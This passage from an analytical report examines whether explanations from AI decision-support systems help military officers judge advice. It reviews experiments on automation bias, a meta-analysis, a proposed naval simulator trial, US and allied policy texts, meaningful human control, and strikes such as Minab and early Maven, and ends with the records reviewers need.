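| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third row algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

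The third row almost certainly overstates algorithm aversion. Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft, and about 44 per cent of all judgements came with AI advice, which gives roughly 520 advised judgements. That nearly equals the 516 in the table, so the analysis seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was right, saw correct advice and changed nothing would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

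The second row is sounder, but it isn't a hold-out rate, because it counts all the judgements rather than only those in which a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so if the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, their hold-out rate was roughly 90 per cent. The same calculation gives roughly 65 per cent for the public, whose practice score was 52 per cent.

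With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The difference remained, with their model predicting that cadets would follow wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Among the public, the rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the source was human or AI made little difference to either group. A questionnaire would not have revealed these differences between the groups, whose average scores for trust in AI were 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

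Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results but say they cannot prove it. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, all the cadets attended one American institution, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Comparing cadets before and after a course on AI would be a better test of training.

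### Australian trainee officers and on-screen labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels change decisions about using force. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. They played a gunner protecting colleagues, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each clip showed a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and these labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

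The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

However, trusting one's own eyes doesn't always lead to good decisions. If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, its figures imply that in one series of clips, participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only 29 per cent when he carried a camera. With blurrier video, the figures were 82 and 14 per cent. So most participants shot a man who was holding a camera. Correct labels could have improved many of those decisions but apparently did not. In the other series, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time,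 so labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. A label is also closer to a bare recommendation than to an explanation, because the word "camera" beside an object gives users no reason to believe the software over their own impression. A close-up of the object, with the software's confidence and its second-best guess, might have helped more.

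### What explanations add outside the military

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose the correct category. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, so tasks with different scales can be compared.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
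| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.52 means that the average person given advice with explanations does better than about 70 per cent of people without help. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person given explanations does better than about 54 per cent of people given the advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice itself. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the extra benefit of explanations falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

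The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had a small positive effect (0.11), but Haag could not distinguish the effects of examples (0.07) or counterfactuals (−0.02) from zero. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. Results varied a good deal between studies, so a particular explanation may help or hurt more than the average suggests.

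An average near zero could also result from large opposite effects, as with explanation A, which changed both rates by 30 points and left accuracy at 74. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. All but two of the studies used novices.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose a reason for the harm. They showed 200 people a software estimate for each of 12 cars and asked whether the car was worth more or less than $15,000. The software was normally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced each estimate.

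People who found the software more transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with more switches to wrong advice. Among people with similar beliefs, those who found the software more transparent made fewer such switches. In the researchers' model, the harmful effect through these beliefs (+0.43) was larger than the protective effect (−0.26), so greater perceived transparency was associated with more switches to wrong advice overall. It was also associated with more switches to correct advice.

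This evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks. The study assigned explanations at random, but not how transparent people found the software, and people who tend to trust software may also tend to call it clear. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and switching was only 0.11 for wrong advice and 0.04 for correct advice, and neither was statistically significant with 200 people. The finding about responsibility is still worth testing on officers, who know they will answer for the decision.

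Johnson tested whether people judge advice better when the stakes are higher. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with AI advice. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the bonus for accuracy was £1.50, while for the high-stakes group the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 pictures and gave no reasons for its advice.

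| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate (median) | 61% | 67% |
| Hold-out rate (median) | 42% | 33% |

With higher stakes, people took longer but were no more accurate, and they made significantly more errors when the advice was wrong. The difference in how often they held out against wrong advice, taken alone, just missed statistical significance. Both groups reported the same median trust. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to hold out against wrong advice, but this advantage disappeared in the higher-stakes group. More thought therefore doesn't prove better judgement, which is a reason for caution about the "more thoughtful evaluations" in *Black Box Warfare*.

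### Do soldiers trust machines too much or too little?

The military experiments mostly suggest that participants trusted AI advice too little, or at least not too much. The Israeli personnel were warier of software than of officers, the cadets seldom switched to wrong advice, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored the labels. The civilians in Matschak's and Johnson's experiments followed a good deal of wrong advice. These results don't establish that soldiers are more sceptical than civilians, because the tasks differed as much as the people.

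One difference between the military and civilian experiments is whether people could check the advice. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, and the Australians could see, or thought they could see, what the stranger was carrying. Matschak's participants found the car prices hard to judge, and Johnson thinks that uncertainty about the creatures may have led people to defer to the software. A captain can look at a radar track but cannot see whether a transponder reply is fake. In that respect, the captain's position is closer to that of the civilian participants, so the danger of too much trust is greater than the military results suggest.

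Another difference is what people do if they accept the advice. In *Black Box Warfare*, accepting the software's information meant approving a strike, and reluctance grew with the likely harm to civilians. On the ship, the assessment "very likely an airliner" is a reason to hold fire. A captain who is wary of killing people based on a machine's assessment might readily accept the same machine's assessment that an aircraft is harmless. A captain whose greatest fear is an attack on the crew might do the opposite. An experiment on strike approvals can't show which would happen.

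Reports from real wars provide little evidence on whether explanations help operators judge AI advice. According to early accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests people as targets, operators had only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts are probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence in a target commanders had agreed to require. They add that standing procedures could direct staff to trust software more than it deserves. Showing an operator an explanation would do little to change the commanders' requirement or the procedures, and an experiment on individuals would not detect the effect of either.

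The same person can both ignore correct advice and follow wrong advice. Without an explanation, the officer with 100 aircraft ignored ten pieces of correct advice and followed six wrong ones. If a navy raised its officers' trust in AI advice in general, they would ignore correct advice less often but follow wrong advice more often. Lowering their trust would have the opposite effect.

These experiments do not show whether explanations help officers tell good advice from bad. The two that scored right and wrong answers gave participants no explanations, and the one with explanations measured approval. The experiments have other gaps as well. Cadets and trainees have not commanded a ship, and Israeli personnel have recent experience of war that most others lack. Each task used one picture, one clip or one proposal, with no conflicting reports from other domains and no new information partway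 through. The cadets had only 7 or 10 seconds, which is much less than the captain's four minutes and too short to read reasons.

### A fair trial for the ship

A navy could use a simulator to test whether explanations help officers judge AI advice. It should assign displays to officers at random, and comparing five groups would separate the possible causes of any improvement.

| What the officer sees | What a comparison with the full rationale would test |
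|---|---|
| The reports, with no assessment | Whether the system as a whole helps |
| The assessment and its probability | Whether reasons add anything to the advice |
| The assessment and a text of equal length about how the software works in general | Whether the content of the reasons matters, or only the presence of text |
| The evidence for and against each hypothesis, with no assessment | Whether people judge better without a recommendation |
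| The assessment and the full rationale | – |

The second group matters most. In Haag's figures, the benefit came almost entirely from the advice, so a trial that compared advice plus a rationale only with no help would make the explanation seem responsible for that benefit.

Each officer could face 40 encounters. As in Johnson's experiment, the software would be right in 28 and wrong in 12, unless trials at sea had given a more realistic error rate. In six of the wrong cases, the rationale would contain a clue to the error. For example, it might show that the assessment depends on one transponder reply in an area with a warning about fake replies, or that the radar signals fit two aircraft. In the other six, the rationale would contain no clue, for example because the log held a mislabelled signal.

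If the rationale improves judgement, officers who see it should catch more of the first six errors than officers who see only the assessment, while accepting just as much correct advice. If they also reject more of the other 34 assessments, right and wrong alike, the rationale has only made them more suspicious. Half of the wrong cases in each set should involve airliners and half military aircraft, so that the researchers can see whether the display makes officers more likely to say "military".

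The order of the cases also matters. Johnson made the first six pieces of advice correct so that an early mistake would not affect how people judged the rest. A navy should also put some errors after a long run of correct advice, because people check advice less when a system has been reliable.

The researchers could copy another part of Johnson's design to calculate the two rates without asking officers for a first answer mid-encounter. Officers would judge all the cases without the software, then judge them again later with it, in a different order. Johnson's pilot participants did not notice the repeats, but officers might recognize a memorable encounter, so the navy should change details such as call signs and bearings.

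The encounters should last four minutes and include radio traffic, other duties and a notice that arrives partway through. Half could be quiet and half busy, since time pressure changes how people use advice. Serving watch officers would be better participants than cadets. Some sessions should use whole crews, because a ship's captain hears the assessment from other people as well as reading it.

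To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hold-out rate from 70 to 80 per cent, the navy would need about 290 relevant decisions in each group if every decision were independent. If each officer's own answer were right in eight of the twelve wrong-advice cases, 36 officers per group would be enough. But decisions by one person tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about 87 officers, or 435 for all five groups. Detecting an average effect as small as Haag's 0.09 would take about 1,940 people in each of two groups. A trial that measured only average accuracy could therefore miss a useful change in how officers handle wrong advice.

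Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards that the trial could test in extra groups if enough officers were available. The display could warn that an explanation is only an approximation, remind the officer of who makes the final decision, or ask for a reason before the officer changes an answer. Asking for a reason takes time, so the trial should record how long each decision took.

The researchers should publish their analysis plan before the first session and report every officer they exclude. Haag found that the main sources of possible bias included poor reporting of random assignment, missing analysis plans and large exclusions. The navy should also set the pass mark in advance. It might require that the hold-out rate rise by at least ten points, that the switch rate fall by no more than five, and that officers mistake no more airliners for military aircraft than they do with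 the assessment alone. Officers could also rate their trust in the system, but a high rating should not count towards a pass.

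## Legal responsibility, human control and records

A trial can show whether a rationale improves decisions on average, but an investigator reviewing a real encounter has to establish whether a particular captain had a fair chance to decide well and who is responsible for the result.

The laws of war place that responsibility on people. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most NATO members have. These rules don't mention AI or explanations, and they apply regardless of the software a ship carries. Lawyers judge a commander by the information available at the time, so the rationale matters legally as part of what the captain knew.

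### What the official texts require

Official policies are more specific about AI, but most of them bind only the organization that issued them.

| Text | Force | What it asks of explanation or human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the Pentagon, for weapon systems | Appropriate human judgment over force; technology that relevant staff can explain |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Binding on US agencies, but gives nobody a right to sue | AI that people can monitor and correct |
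| US defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Law | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive |
| Senate committee's draft act for 2027 | Not law | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence | Appropriate human oversight |
| NATO's principles for AI in defence (2021, revised 2024) | Political commitment | Clear human responsibility; explainable and traceable AI |
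| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Political commitment | Users who understand a system's limits; documentation that defence staff can audit |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls for technology and data that are "explainable by relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit them. Under this wording, personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the system need not give reasons for each output. A navy could arguably comply by employing an engineer who understands the software, while the captain sees only a label. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators readily understand, but it does not mention reasons there either.

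The directive applies only to weapon systems. It probably covers the ship's display if the display is part of a combat system that guides missiles, but not if it only informs the captain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs weapons. Software that waits for a person's approval would still seem to fall outside that definition, though the paper elsewhere favours including any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

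The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive never defines it. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that the phrase does not require manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself.

US policy moved towards speed in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January that contains the line "speed wins". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. However, the directive seems to have stayed in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days,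 by 3 September. Nearly two weeks after that deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 version as current. No replacement appears to be public.

NSPM-11 requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability. The closest requirement is controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A crew could meet that definition by watching results and switching the software off, even if the software gave no reasons for its outputs.

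Congress has so far legislated mainly about its own access to information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive and explain why. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would go further, making the Pentagon keep records of target-selection data and logic and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House draft was less specific. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Negotiators can change or drop anything in a committee draft, and the bill becomes law only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

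Allied texts use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites the November 2024 version of JSP 936 for the British standard of "appropriate human oversight". Wider British policy refers to meaningful human control and states that the relevant people should understand both a system and its outputs. NATO's principles and the Political Declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed, are promises between governments about what they intend to do, and neither is legally binding.

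None of these texts states what a captain must see on the screen, how long it must stay there, or how to test whether the captain understood it.

### Six conditions for human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2019, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory made the idea more concrete by listing six conditions that a person needs. An explanation can help with three of them.

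| Condition | Can an explanation supply it? | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | No | Orders or habit may push the captain to follow the software |
| Ability to influence the system | No | The captain needs a working way to correct or override it |
| Time | No, and reading uses some up | The short rationale takes 15 of the 240 seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | Partly | It shows that the assessment depends on one transponder reply, but cannot supply a report that nobody sent |
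| Understanding of the system | Partly | It shows why the software gave this answer; training has to show how it usually fails |
| Ability to predict the system | A little | "50 per cent without the reply" tells the captain how the assessment would change, but not how the software would handle an unfamiliar signal |

A captain who understands that the transponder reply is doubtful is still not in control if they have only three seconds left or cannot stop an automatic response. A better explanation module would not solve either problem.

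Witnesses made a similar point to a congressional human rights commission in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI in Ukraine has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. To claim meaningful control, a navy would therefore need evidence on all six conditions, including how often its officers overrule the software and what happens to them when they do.

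### Wood's case against relying on explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) thinks explanations matter much less to the people who use military AI than to those who design and repair it. He assumes throughout that armed forces are trying to obey the law.

He first argues that many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals follows fixed criteria. Its users need to know when it will and won't work, which they can learn in training without being able to explain its circuits. He also considers some opaque AI fairly harmless. Software that flies a fighter in a dogfight may choose its turns for reasons nobody can reconstruct, but it has few opportunities to mistake a civilian for a target.

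Explanations may be of limited use even for opaque systems that could make serious mistakes. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If a person supervises it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood cites an image classifier whose highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as that for "transverse flute". He also worries that explanations will make a system look easy to use, leading forces to assign people who have trained only on similar systems, or to treat explainability as a formality.

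Wood would rather have forces train each person with a particular system, as they train a handler with a dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, such as a search for food. Describing one kind as "faster and more frantic" would mean little to someone who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining Buddy's behaviour but worse at predicting it.

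Humanitarian bodies and some legal scholars give explanation a larger role. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The legal scholars Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), found that the laws of war do not regulate opaque AI directly, but argued that using a fully opaque system could still break the law because commanders could not foresee its effects and investigators could not explain them afterwards. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

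The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Red Cross wants people to be able to explain a weapon's effects, and a well-trained operator might manage that without a written explanation from the software. Wood accepts that explanations help after something has gone wrong, which is also when investigators need them. The experiments in which explanations added little beyond the AI's advice support his caution.

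His dog analogy works less well for decision support. Familiarity helps with mistakes a system has made before, but the captain could not learn from years of using the ship's software that today's transponder reply may be fake. An update can also change the software overnight so that it no longer behaves as its users expect, which doesn't happen with a dog. And the captain needs to know more than whether the software is usually right, because the law requires a judgment about this aircraft.

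Wood cites the *Vincennes* as an example of poor teamwork between people and machines that better explanations would not have fixed. But a note showing where the crew's "F-14" label came from would have been an explanation, and might have helped the team work better.

### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI could make wars much more destructive even if explanations worked perfectly and officers rejected every unlawful target.

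The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but don't require them. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike every lawful target. Software removes much of that limit on finding and striking targets. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, which would come to 18,250 a year.

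Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, applies to each attack separately. If every attack were lawful and one civilian died for every ten attacks, 100 attacks would kill 10 civilians and 18,250 would kill 1,825. An accurate rationale for each attack would not change the total, because it explains why a target is lawful but does not address whether to attack so many. A display could show the running total of expected civilian deaths, but someone would still have to set a limit.

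Shereshevsky and Shany discuss, as one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that AI helps to plan. The law could presume such a strike illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and that defenders might respond by hiding among civilians. He also describes the argument as theoretical. Nobody yet knows whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

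### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at at least 168, including over 100 children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

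AI's role has not been established. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help that day, but that does not show that Maven proposed the school, labelled it as military or ranked it. People could have selected it from an old list without AI, or software could have passed on a mistake people made years earlier.

The wall makes outdated information a plausible cause, though the images do not show what information the planners had. If a database still listed the building as part of the base, a faithful explanation would have repeated the mistake, giving the building's location inside the compound as the reason for classifying it as military. The only warning would have been the date of the information, at least nine years earlier.

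### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

The public may not learn for years that AI was involved in an attack. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters fired on a vehicle that was carrying three farm workers home, according to a survivor named Barakat. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the project. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

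The software correctly detected a vehicle. An explanation of that detection could have highlighted the correct part of the picture without giving any reason to think that the people in the vehicle were fighters. A reviewer would need to know who judged that they were fighters, and from what evidence.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars' analysis found that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that such software protects civilians by making strikes more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The US government classifies which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with those that did not. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised civilian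 harm by itself. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

### What a reviewer needs

These cases suggest what a force should store with each explanation, beyond the provenance of the reports behind it.

| What to store | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| When someone made each observation, and when a person last checked it | Whether the decision depended on an outdated fact, as may have happened in Minab |
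| Whether AI contributed, and to which step | Whether the software found the target, judged it hostile or did neither |
| The exact text and map on the screen | What the person could have known |
| When each item appeared and disappeared, and which details the person opened | Whether there was time to read it |
| What the person accepted, changed or rejected, with any reason given | Whether anyone was exercising judgment |

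The first row needs two dates because someone may have saved an entry last month for a building that nobody has looked at in ten years.

On the ship, the record would show the first rationale on the screen from 14:00:25 until the second replaced it at 14:01:05. Suppose the captain orders a radio warning and holds fire at 14:02:00. The second rationale has then been visible for 55 seconds, and its 89 words take about 22 seconds to read, so the captain has had time to read it, though the record cannot prove that the captain did. If the captain had instead fired at 14:01:12, there would have been time to read only 28 words. The captain would have read that someone was faking transponder replies in the area, but not that this aircraft's reply might be worthless or that the crew should look for a second aircraft.

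Some problems are visible only across many records. If a navy's officers accepted 990 of 1,000 AI assessments after three seconds each, a reviewer would doubt that they were checking anything, even though each acceptance might look reasonable alone. The navy therefore has to keep records of uneventful decisions as well as disasters. It should also record overrides that turned out to be wrong, or its officers will seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

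The record should contain the explanation as the captain saw it, because running the model again months later may produce different reasons, especially after an update. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in input can substantially change the output of statistical AI. He said this makes it important to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

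Good records can also lead to unfair blame for the person who makes the final decision. A log showing that a warning appeared at 14:01:05 makes it easy to blame the captain for ignoring it, but the captain did not choose the software, set its error rate or decide that four minutes was enough. If an officer entered the wrong area for the cyber notice, the captain may never have seen the warning. The record should therefore also name who approved the system for use, who set its thresholds and who entered each correction, so that investigators can examine their actions too.
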